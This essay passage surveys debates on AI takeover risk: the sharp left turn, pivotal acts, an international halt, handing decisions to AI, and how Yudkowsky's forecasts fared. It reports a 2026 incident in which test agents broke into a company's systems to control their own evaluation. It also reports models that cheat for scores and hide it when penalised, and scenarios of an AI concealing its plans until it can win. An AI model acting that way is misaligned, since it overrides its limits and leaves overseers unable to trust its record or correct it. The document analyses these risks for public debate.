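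Those ancestors couldn't have aimed at genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept. Their descendants understand it, but most don't care about maximising it. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. Soares concludes that human abilities grew enough to take people to the Moon, while human behaviour stopped matching natural selection's criterion.

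Yudkowsky stresses the timing. By his rough dates, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and people then still behaved much as natural selection "intended". Contraception and other modern technology came in a short burst at the end. An observer who checked on humans every thousand years would have recorded success each time until almost the last visit.

### Pope's reply

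The alignment researcher Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Natural selection built brains that could learn fast, but in most animal species nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, after a few years or decades. Only genes pass to the next generation, and they change very slowly.

Pope roughly estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. Once people could teach their children, some of this learning began to accumulate. Even if culture kept only one part in 10,000 of it, and each brain update achieved no more than one evolutionary update, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than genes could improve. In Pope's view, individual brains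 had been improving smoothly, and the human leap came because culture let their learning accumulate.

AI developers don't have a comparable reserve to release. They already spend most of their compute on training a large model, not on searching through millions of small learners that they delete afterwards. Starting each new model from scratch wastes relatively little compute, because each model uses far more than the last. If every model used ten times as much compute as its predecessor, reusing all the compute from every earlier model would add only about 11% to the newest one. Pope also cites a method with an inner and an outer learning process, in which the inner one used 10 to 40 times as much compute as the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner process's compute.

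He answers the argument about goals separately. To test whether an AI's values survive new conditions, developers train it in one environment and then use the same AI in another. Human evolution included no such test, because a modern child's brain learns in the modern world from the beginning, without first learning on the savannah. It has the same built-in rewards for sugar and companionship that ancient humans had. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two separate training runs than like one AI before and after release.

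Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AI speeds up AI research or because AI systems gather their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and thinks researchers can test alignment during either. He considers the second riskier, because a model's values come largely from its data. He also lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and eleven recent improvements in AI. He expects none of the improvements to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, although the improvements' inventors made no special effort to keep the techniques working. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure.

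This is a strong reply to the claim that evolution shows a jump is coming, but it is less reassuring about an AI's goals. Pope says no sensible developer would copy evolution by building a learner whose rewards leave out what the developer wants. But developers reward what their raters approve of, and Yudkowsky had already objected that raters make systematic errors and that an AI can manipulate them. An AI could learn to pursue approval without any sudden acceleration.

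### Learning without a teacher

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thought that Pope went too far in dismissing evolution altogether. He argued that if people had to discard each comparison with a past case as soon as somebody could explain the case's mechanism, they could hardly ever use one. A reader of Pope's essay pointed out that it doesn't explain a second leap, in which farming societies pulled far ahead of other human groups after humans had already had language and culture for tens of thousands of years.

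Byrnes, who defended the "brain in a box" scenario, accepts much of Pope's case. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he agrees that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed forecasts. But he thinks Pope explains only part of what culture did. He argues that progress requires people to come up with new ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Language models already take in human ideas from text, as Pope says, but in early 2025 Byrnes thought publicly available models could hardly select good ideas and build on them without people.

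Byrnes illustrates this with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has taught them anything. An AI can do something similar with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. Humans developed mathematics without one, by judging whether ideas made sense, and they use the same judgment in economics and military strategy, where no program can check the answer. Byrnes expects AI to acquire this general ability at some point, and he considers that transition the sharp left turn.

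AI has since advanced quickly in mathematics. In November 2026, an 80,000 Hours summary of three lectures Christiano gave that month described AI as having already automated the subject. Byrnes would probably not count this as the sharp left turn, because programs can check many of the results.

In place of the comparison with evolution, he imagines a designer called Ev who created humans 100,000 years ago. She wanted them to spread their genes, gave them suitable drives, tested them in Africa and then left them alone until 2025.

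| Part of AI development | Soares's comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Natural selection | Ev |
| Training | Selection over many generations | One person's lifetime of learning |
| Trained AI | The human species | An adult |
| AI working unsupervised | Humanity after its abilities took off | The 100,000 years of Ev's absence |

This avoids Pope's objection, because Ev designs a learner and its rewards, as a developer would, and doesn't discard each generation's learning by mistake. When she returns, people have almost the same brains, but they now have nuclear weapons, ice cream, contraception and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave them. Their own discoveries have created situations that she never tested. Byrnes thinks an AI that makes discoveries on its own will also create situations that its developers never tested.

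Whether Ev should be disappointed is debatable. By Byrnes's account, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have both argued that evolution did fairly well, since humanity has not died out, most people still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Byrnes replies that Ev would be surprised either way, and that developers can't count on the surprises being pleasant.

Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, reverse the original claim and argue that alignment should extend further than ability. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he opposes making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to inventions nobody has thought of yet. Byrnes accepts this if the AI firmly wants to do what people want, but he doubts that this motive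 would survive repeated changes in the AI's understanding of the world.

Developers also have advantages that Ev lacked. They can watch an AI while it works, and a reader of Byrnes's post adds that they can describe what they want in far more detail. Ev gave people a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from court judgments, philosophy books and millions of accounts of how people felt. Soares's distinction between knowing and caring applies to these descriptions too. Supervision is a more serious difference, and Byrnes concedes that it "really changes the mental image". He worries that developers will supervise less closely as AI systems take on work that people can't follow, and that the year or two in which the transition might happen will be wasted.

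### Does smooth progress give developers more than one try?

Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher Will MacAskill both objected that the 2025 book still depends on a jump it doesn't defend. Max Harms answered from MIRI's side. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, by an alignment researcher, says the authors implicitly assume a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that is not. It adds that they treat AI as either too weak to help much with alignment research or already too dangerous to use for it.

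A commenter under that review, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that continuous progress does not close the gap between the time when developers can observe their failures and the time when "failure kills the observer". He argued that one of the steps still takes AI across that gap, however small the steps are.

The reviewer accepted that AI might become widespread enough to cause extinction-scale damage if all of it turned malicious at once. But he expected a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and doing real work with more freedom. If Bob had first been an intern, then a manager, then the real mayor of a town and the real governor of a province, his employers would know a good deal about him. To surprise them at the end, he would have had to hide his intentions perfectly for years while making mistakes at everything else.

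How much evidence a clean record provides depends on how often a disloyal AI would give itself away. If it does so in 1% of the situations where it might, its chance of getting through 500 of them undetected is roughly 0.99^500, or 0.7%, so a clean record would be strong evidence of loyalty. If it does so only once in 100,000 situations, it gets through all 500 more than 99% of the time, and a clean record is almost no evidence of loyalty. The reviewer expects AI to resemble the first case for a long time, while Yudkowsky's argument requires it to reach the second before it can take over.

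Others in the discussion thought the reviewer was answering a different question. Developers may learn to deal with privacy leaks, harmful answers and small deceptions, and still have no direct test of what an AI does when it could win. One commenter pointed out that even after many successful repairs, missing one fault in the last, most capable system would be enough for failure. Another saw reason for optimism because a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Different conditions don't prove that a method will fail, and the book's argument doesn't show how likely failure is.

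The dispute therefore depends much less on sudden jumps than the reviews suggest. But smooth progress gives developers more chances to see which methods keep working as models improve, and anyone who argues that disaster is nearly certain has to explain why developers would learn so little from those chances. Lawfare's review likewise lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

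### The warnings of 2026

Yudkowsky never ruled out early warnings. In *Follow-ups to the Ngo/Yudkowsky conversation* (2021), he thought there was a better than even chance that an AI would at first plot against its operators openly, because it had not yet realised that it should hide its plans. In his scenario, the AI later conceals its intentions and waits until it is sure of winning. He predicted that the operators would explain away the open plotting or train away its visible signs, and then be relieved when it stopped.

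In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. METR, which investigated that August, thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI moved to contain them on 20 July, when it found that they were probably responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack had by then been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already made it public.

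Christiano believes, according to 80,000 Hours' summary, that the incident followed "almost the same arc" as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to seize complete control. Despite these large differences, the agents broke rules on a real company's systems while people could still stop them. This is evidence against the prediction that AI will look harmless until it can take over.

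The incident is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who had thought an open stage more likely than not. It supports the reviewer's forecast of visible failures that grow over time, but his optimism also depends on developers learning from them, and the early signs of that are mixed. Axios reported in August that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack, a stronger response than the indifference Yudkowsky had predicted. He had also doubted that governments would respond well to a warning, because American institutions changed very little after Covid-19 killed 600,000 people in the United States.

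Christiano reports that AI models increasingly cheat to get high scores, and that when developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly instead. This resembles the change from open to hidden misbehaviour that Yudkowsky described in 2021, although a model that hides a shortcut in a test is not necessarily planning anything larger. Hidden cheating also makes a clean record harder to interpret, because the penalties may have reduced how often models get caught without making them more honest.

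Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He expects the danger to come from a rapid acceleration of AI research, in which developers lose control partway through. He doubts that developers' methods of assessing risk are good enough for them to catch a problem in time, as Mowshowitz (2026) relates in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The July attack gave OpenAI a survivable warning, but its staff still took a week to discover whose agents were responsible. If models begin to improve every few weeks, a delay like that will use up much of the time available for repairs.

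## Pivotal acts: using the first powerful AI to prevent disaster

Even if a company gets alignment right on the first critical try, its rivals will still be building their own systems, using widely available chips and algorithms that researchers keep publishing. If each later project has a 10% chance of producing an AI that kills everyone, humanity has a 59% chance of surviving five such projects and only a 12% chance of surviving twenty. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the company must use its AI for a pivotal act that stops the others.

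The calculation assumes that each new project is as dangerous as the last, whatever the first company's AI does in the meantime. Much of the dispute about pivotal acts is over that assumption.

### What counts as pivotal

*Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". It warns against stretching the definition, because almost anything might influence the far future a little. For example, someone who studies unemployment among lorry drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. The definition excludes such chains because many other things also affect growth.

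The page compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. The dealing continues until an ace turns up. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

| Event | Arbital's classification |
|---|---|
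| Curing cancer | Not pivotal |
| Making a billion dollars on the stock market | Not pivotal |
| Making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive | Potentially pivotal |
| Using a limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences | Potentially pivotal |
| A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline |

In another of Arbital's examples, an AI copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. One week would give them about 190 years to work on alignment, so they would no longer be in a race, though they might still fail.

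In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly, for an act that stops other people from building an AI that destroys the world. Such an act might require a decisive strategic advantage, but it is only one limited use of that power. A treaty could do the same by consent and without any powerful AI, though its members could break it or leave.

### Destroying every graphics processor

Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which an AI builds tiny machines that find and destroy every graphics processing unit, the kind of chip developers use to train and run most AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, because an AI that had to operate in such a complicated environment would be needlessly hard to align. Every pivotal act he knows of is politically unthinkable, so he chose one that takes a slightly more powerful AI than necessary, which he can discuss without endorsing.

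He uses it to test alignment proposals by asking whether the method would work on an AI able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many fail because the AI they describe either couldn't do anything so powerful or would no longer be easy to align if it could.

People have looked for a "pivotal weak act", one that an AI could perform while it was still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky argues that none exists. People who want to stop every other AI project can't do it by themselves, because those who want to continue are about as capable. They would need an AI that can work out things they can't, and he thinks such an AI would be too capable for weakness to keep it safe. They also couldn't let it practise, since others would notice the first failed attempt to destroy the world's GPUs.

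This is a good argument against small gestures, such as having GPT-4 argue for better science on Twitter, one of his own examples. It is weaker as proof that nothing between such gestures and a pivotal act would be useful. An AI could be far better than people at one kind of work, such as finding faults in software, without being a threat in other respects. People may also fail to stop AI projects today because they disagree about the danger, and evidence from weaker systems could change that.

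Yudkowsky doubts that people could check an AI's plan for a pivotal act. Christiano replies that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. If he is right, engineers could verify an AI's design for tamper-proof monitoring chips, for example, even if they couldn't have invented it themselves. But a flaw that the AI had hidden to deceive them would be harder to find than an honest mistake.

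### Who should stop the other projects?

In April 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He had met at least a dozen people who believed that the first laboratory with a safe AI should shut down all the others by force, for example by hacking their computers or destroying their hardware. Critch agreed that AI could cause human extinction, and that some later project probably would if the world let them all continue. But he denied that the first laboratory must therefore stop the others itself. He argued that it will probably develop weaker systems with surprising abilities first, and can show these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate AI.

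He also argued that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. Other institutions won't cooperate with a company that plans to sabotage its competitors. Rivals who hear of the plan from former employees will fear an attack and try to build the necessary AI first. And if the company does build it, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

An EA Forum post, *Claim*, models the racing argument as a simple game between two equally capable developers, though its author had not checked the results carefully. Suppose each racing project has a 20% risk of a catastrophe worth −1 to both developers. A safe AI is worth 1 to whoever builds it first and 0.5 to the other. One developer is already racing. The other is deciding whether to join, and would have an even chance of winning if it did.

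A credible plan for a pivotal act makes it more attractive to race, as Critch feared. If the winner will use its AI to stop the loser, only one project takes the gamble, and joining the race raises the second developer's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.4. If the winner will let the loser continue, both projects take the gamble, and joining lowers the payoff from 0.2 to 0.12. But if both developers race anyway, the act reduces the risk of catastrophe from 36% to 20%, which is Yudkowsky's reason for wanting one.

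Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AI companies planning to build this capability. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, posted that June, he imagined an "AI immune system" consisting of a much more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but he would call it a pivotal process if many states and companies each built part of it. He claimed that trying to coordinate in this way would be safer and more practical, though he did not claim that they would succeed.

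Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another commenter suspected that a non-nuclear pulse would require an explosive warhead, and worried that the system might respond to a false alarm by firing a missile, perhaps into China or Russia.

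Sharing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the need for force, but it may make the work more acceptable, because people tolerate force from a government acting under law that they would resist from a company. Critch's critics mainly doubted that governments would ever agree to act. One said, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan."

### Many small improvements

Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI would be, and consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might use to grow. This free energy presumably includes the badly secured chips and unexploited business opportunities that Byrnes described.

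This changes the estimated risk from later projects. If the first has a 10% chance of killing everyone and each later one is half as dangerous as the one before, humanity has about an 81% chance of surviving them all, however many there are. No single improvement in that series would count as pivotal by Arbital's standard.

Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky misjudges the politics. A company with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He expects them to respond much more strongly than Yudkowsky assumes. He agrees that a policy of not building powerful AI would require the kind of international cooperation that has often failed. But he gives that policy a better chance of succeeding than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving, which makes it odd to prefer a plan that depends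 on an AI Yudkowsky expects to kill everyone.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests replacing "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", a term that leaves open what form the protection takes. Somebody would still have to build an aligned AI capable enough to be part of that system. Christiano's approach also requires this, though it doesn't need a single system to do everything at once.

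His approach also depends on gradual progress, because the helpful systems must arrive well before the dangerous ones. The evidence from 2026 partly supports him, since AI already does a good deal of research without being able to take over. But the same systems also speed up the work that makes AI more dangerous, and it isn't clear which kind of research they help more.

### A laboratory with a six-month lead

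A hypothetical laboratory is six months ahead of its closest competitor, and its managers believe that their AI could disable every rival's data centres. They think there is a 60% chance that it would do this safely, so acting carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and makes sense only if waiting is more dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks waiting would be more dangerous, but he also thinks that nobody is on course to build an AI that deserves 60% confidence. On his assumptions, the managers probably have no good option.

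Overconfidence makes this worse. If five laboratories reach this point and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that its AI is safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one will make that mistake. A general rule that the leading laboratory should act therefore favours the least careful one.

The managers could instead spend the six months testing the system and showing officials what it can do, as Critch's and Christiano's arguments suggest. Six months is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but a sufficiently alarmed government could much more quickly order companies on its own territory to stop. The managers would have to accept losing control of the outcome, and competitors abroad might continue.

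### A government that can enforce a halt

A government doesn't need a superintelligence to close data centres on its own territory. Yudkowsky's argument, that people would already have stopped AI if they could, therefore applies mainly to data centres in other countries, which a government would need agreement or threats to close. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI, examines a "Threat of Sabotage" regime as well as international agreements. A threat to attack another country's data centres might deter it from racing, but it could also start a war.

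Enforcement would also get harder over time. Suppose training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms triple the efficiency of training every year. The same training would take about 400 chips after five years and only two after ten. Gundlach's results suggest that some of the gains may not apply at such small scales. But inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would probably miss a dangerous training run eventually, so a long halt has to restrict research as well as hardware.

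In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that if all the powerful actors held back, this would only delay the disaster, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere on Earth. He mentioned that exception in passing, but it has since become MIRI's main goal.

### From pivotal acts to an international halt

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and announced the change early the next year. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction. But governments now seemed more likely to act, he wrote, because policymakers had begun to discuss that risk seriously since the release of ChatGPT. MIRI would prioritize policy and communications over research. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024) wrote that the objective was to convince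 the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide.

MIRI's new strategy replaces its old remedy, but the change is not evidence against the argument for that remedy. In May 2026 MIRI still held that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if anyone built a superhuman AI with present methods. It had lost hope that anybody could align the first such AI in time to use it safely. To refute the argument, someone would have to show that a world with many aligned AI systems could keep a dangerous one in check.

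Part of the old remedy also remains. According to a footnote in the 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares think people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment. They want humanity to enhance its own intelligence first, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave the problem to the smarter people that produces. Arbital lists such enhancement among potential pivotal acts, but in that plan an AI might make it possible, while in the new one governments would have to stop AI first. One reader objected that copying minds seems many decades away. If so, the halt might have to last that long.

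MIRI's governance researchers have drafted the necessary treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification. In a talk that August, Scher compared the plan to past arms control agreements and acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. In the paper, Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

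MIRI has since collected statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures to show that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017, though this doesn't mean China would admit inspectors.

### Pacing and Plan A

Company leaders have made a milder proposal. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that. Inspection alone doesn't slow anything, though the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) calls the plan a slowdown. Arbital's card game also includes a card that makes the dealer go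 1% slower, and it isn't pivotal. Pacing helps only if people use the extra time to make later systems safer.

In July, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, set out a more ambitious plan in *AI 2040*, a recommendation written as a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the major powers enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which they could destroy each other's AI hardware.

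In the timetable summarised by the Japanese news site ITmedia, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models while people go on using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium, whose members then hold AI at the level of top human experts until 2039 while researchers learn to train honest systems and verify that they are safe. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Even with the pause, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

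Plan A nearly reverses the older strategy by eliminating the leader's advantage, which a pivotal act would exploit. It keeps the threat to destroy hardware, but states would make that threat, as Critch wanted. Its timetable already looks too slow to the people who wrote it. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 and called for an urgent slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They added that companies are not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the method for training it.

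### Leaving decisions to AI

If nobody performs a pivotal act and no government enforces a halt, something else has to control dangerous AI for as long as people can build it. In late 2026, people began to dispute whether AI companies expect their own systems to control dangerous AI and make many of humanity's other decisions. Critics call this expectation "handoverism". Mowshowitz has collected the main statements in the dispute.

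Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned about the risks of such a handover and asked the government to make companies report how much of their AI research they have automated. Axios reported that executives at rival companies were criticising a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will to AI. He wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea" and that democratic processes should govern AI.

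Amodei distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he thinks AI should often take over. AI research falls between the two, because whoever designs the next AI partly determines its goals. Amodei acknowledged this danger, and Anthropic had said earlier in November that it did not expect that its AI, Claude, could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

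Mowshowitz accepts that the denial matches Amodei's public record. But he thinks most companies have no workable alternative to a handover, so one may happen even though their leaders don't want it. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. Plan A also leaves room for a handover. According to ITmedia, people could begin to give AI control of infrastructure and armed forces after 2040, once they had established that it was safe.

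The computer scientist Boaz Barak believes people can stay in charge. He would use aligned AI to monitor other systems and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This resembles Christiano's gradual approach. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak thinks the plan will fail on the present course because AI is improving too fast. The plan would need a limit on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

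## Scoring the early forecasts

Every proposal to slow AI down relies on a forecast of what will happen otherwise. Some of the people making the most alarming forecasts have been making them for more than twenty years, and many of their early predictions have had time to come true or fail. Critics who say the older arguments aged poorly make three separate complaints.

Critics make three complaints about Yudkowsky's early forecasts. The first is that particular predictions failed. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, called his record "at best fairly mixed". The second is that he was wrong about how people would build AI, and one LessWrong comment says his view of the brain "hasn't aged well". The third is that no event before the predicted catastrophe could prove the theory wrong, a complaint summed up in the title of an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu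 (2025), *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

The complaint that events have refuted Yudkowsky's forecasts and the complaint that no event could refute them must be about different claims. We can check his account of how AI would develop against the last two decades, but we mostly can't check his claim about what happens once AI passes some critical point.

### Predictions with dates

Garfinkel's oldest example is from 1999, when Yudkowsky, then about twenty, wrote that nanotechnology, which would let people build machines atom by atom, would probably arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and wipe out humanity by default. He proposed building a superintelligence first, which Garfinkel understands to be a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to develop an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around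 2008 or 2010. The institute also worked on Flare, a programming language for building this AI, and said it expected to use Flare to solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language.

These predictions failed. Yudkowsky has disavowed his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel says Yudkowsky has mainly explained why he took so long to see the alignment problem, not why he was so confident about the dates. Garfinkel thinks the nanotechnology forecast is still relevant because Yudkowsky was then, as he is now, far more certain than most people that a new technology would soon cause a catastrophe.

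Garfinkel acknowledged that he had selected Yudkowsky's bad predictions, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in his post. His examples show that Yudkowsky has been badly overconfident several times, but not what share of his predictions were overconfident. Christiano added that Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that the Higgs boson did not exist.

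One commenter replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original work in a new field, since people who never make bold claims can't get them wrong. The commenter suggested that readers could correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, for example by treating his 90% as 45%, and still learn from him which dangers to take seriously. That is reasonable advice for choosing what to study, but people who allocate money also need the probabilities. Another commenter gave the example of work to prevent extinction from engineered pandemics, which can make a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in half of all cases if the risk from AI is 50%. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

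In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) complained that Yudkowsky implied he was a better forecaster than the users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, although he had no record there to compare with theirs. The post originally said he had "claimed" a great record, but Jotto999 changed the word to "implied" after Kokotajlo objected that it was unfair. Kokotajlo agreed, however, that Yudkowsky had hardly any track record.

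### The debate with Hanson, item by item

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the LessWrong user 1a3orn graded the predictions Yudkowsky and Hanson had made in the 700-page book of their debate. Using a single document made it harder to select only the good or bad predictions. For each prediction on which there was now strong evidence, 1a3orn asked who would have been more surprised by events, someone who had believed Yudkowsky or someone who had believed Hanson.

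Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to build an AI by entering a vast number of facts by hand. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, but today's leading AI systems don't need Cyc's facts. Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no knowledge of the real world. As a test, he suggested replacing all the English names in an AI's database with random strings and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as ever, but Cyc might only be able to count and check some simple logic.

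Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first. 1a3orn counts this only a little in Yudkowsky's favour, because both men were very uncertain about the timing.

Hanson did better on whether AI projects could learn from one another. In 2008, researchers were using many incompatible designs, and Yudkowsky thought this would keep any AI's self-improvements from spreading to others. He wrote that even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concept of an apple, and so would effectively think in different languages. Hanson expected designs to converge as the technology matured, as car designs had. They did, above all on the transformer, and improvements to the transformer help with text, speech and images.

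1a3orn also points out that engineers can average the internal numbers of two image generators with different fine-tuning and get a working model. This is weaker evidence for Hanson than it looks, because such generators usually start as copies of the same model, whereas Yudkowsky's two AIs had learned about apples separately. The spread of ideas between rival companies is better evidence for Hanson and matters more to whether a takeoff would be local.

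Compute is the most important item. Yudkowsky thought the quality of a mind's algorithms mattered more than its size or speed. He roughly estimated that a mind of about human intelligence could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. But according to 1a3orn, the compute used for machine learning doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, an increase of about 65,000-fold, and improvements in performance nearly always depended on this growth.

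Yudkowsky was therefore wrong about how people would build capable AI. Nobody has settled the separate question of whether a human-level mind could run on an old desktop. Algorithms have improved a great deal, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, only developers who were also adding compute got the largest gains.

1a3orn leaves two further items open. One is how much AI needs accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did without it, but language models depend on it, and DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started.

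Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how many new ideas it would take to get from the AI of the time to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky suggested about ten, or perhaps only one or two, while Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small insights. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which fits Hanson's view. But if Yudkowsky meant that a simple design would be enough, language models fit his view quite well.

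1a3orn concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, but adds that a reader who weighted the items differently could call it a draw or put Hanson far ahead.

Counting the items also overstates the evidence, because they are not independent. Hanson's wins on shared knowledge, shared improvements and compute all follow largely from the success of deep learning. Three independent wins that each doubled the odds in his favour would multiply those odds by eight, but three consequences of the same event could multiply them by something closer to two.

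The method also depends heavily on the judge's interpretation. In a comment under Jotto999's post, Zack_M_Davis warned that deciding afterwards whose worldview made events less surprising is too subjective to count as a forecasting record. Someone who can rationalise a view can usually also rationalise why events fit it. One reader of 1a3orn's post had the impression that 1a3orn had interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson would not have accepted.

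Another exchange under Jotto999's post, about small teams, shows how a more specific forecast can change somebody's mind. Christiano argued that it was even less plausible than in 2008 that nine people could take over the world with AI, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars. The user habryka, who helps build LessWrong, replied that teams of about ten would keep advancing the state of the art, and recalled that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2. Ten months later, Zack_M_Davis counted 290 names in GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his view and said he had become less confident in it over the past year.

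### What the brain was supposed to show

Jacob Cannell criticises the reasons behind Yudkowsky's forecasts. According to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Yudkowsky assumes that the brain is inefficient hardware running badly organised software, a "kludgy mess of spaghetti-code". If so, an AI that could rewrite its own program might become vastly more intelligent without new chips. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, gives the example of an AI that goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days.

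If the brain is already efficient, AI self-improvement is slower, because most gains have to come from more hardware and training. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two theories of the brain. According to the older one, evolved modularity, evolution built many specialised parts, each with its own inherited methods. According to the other, the brain has a fairly simple, general learning method and gains most of its abilities from experience. The second theory suggests that people could build powerful AI by training a simple learning system on a large scale, which is roughly what AI companies have done.

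This counts against Yudkowsky's expectations about how AI would be built, but it doesn't make a superintelligence less dangerous. One reader replied that even if Cannell is right, a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Cannell himself describes the brain as a million times slower than digital computers. If the brain is efficient, the AI needs a lot of electricity and hardware, but it isn't limited to human ability.

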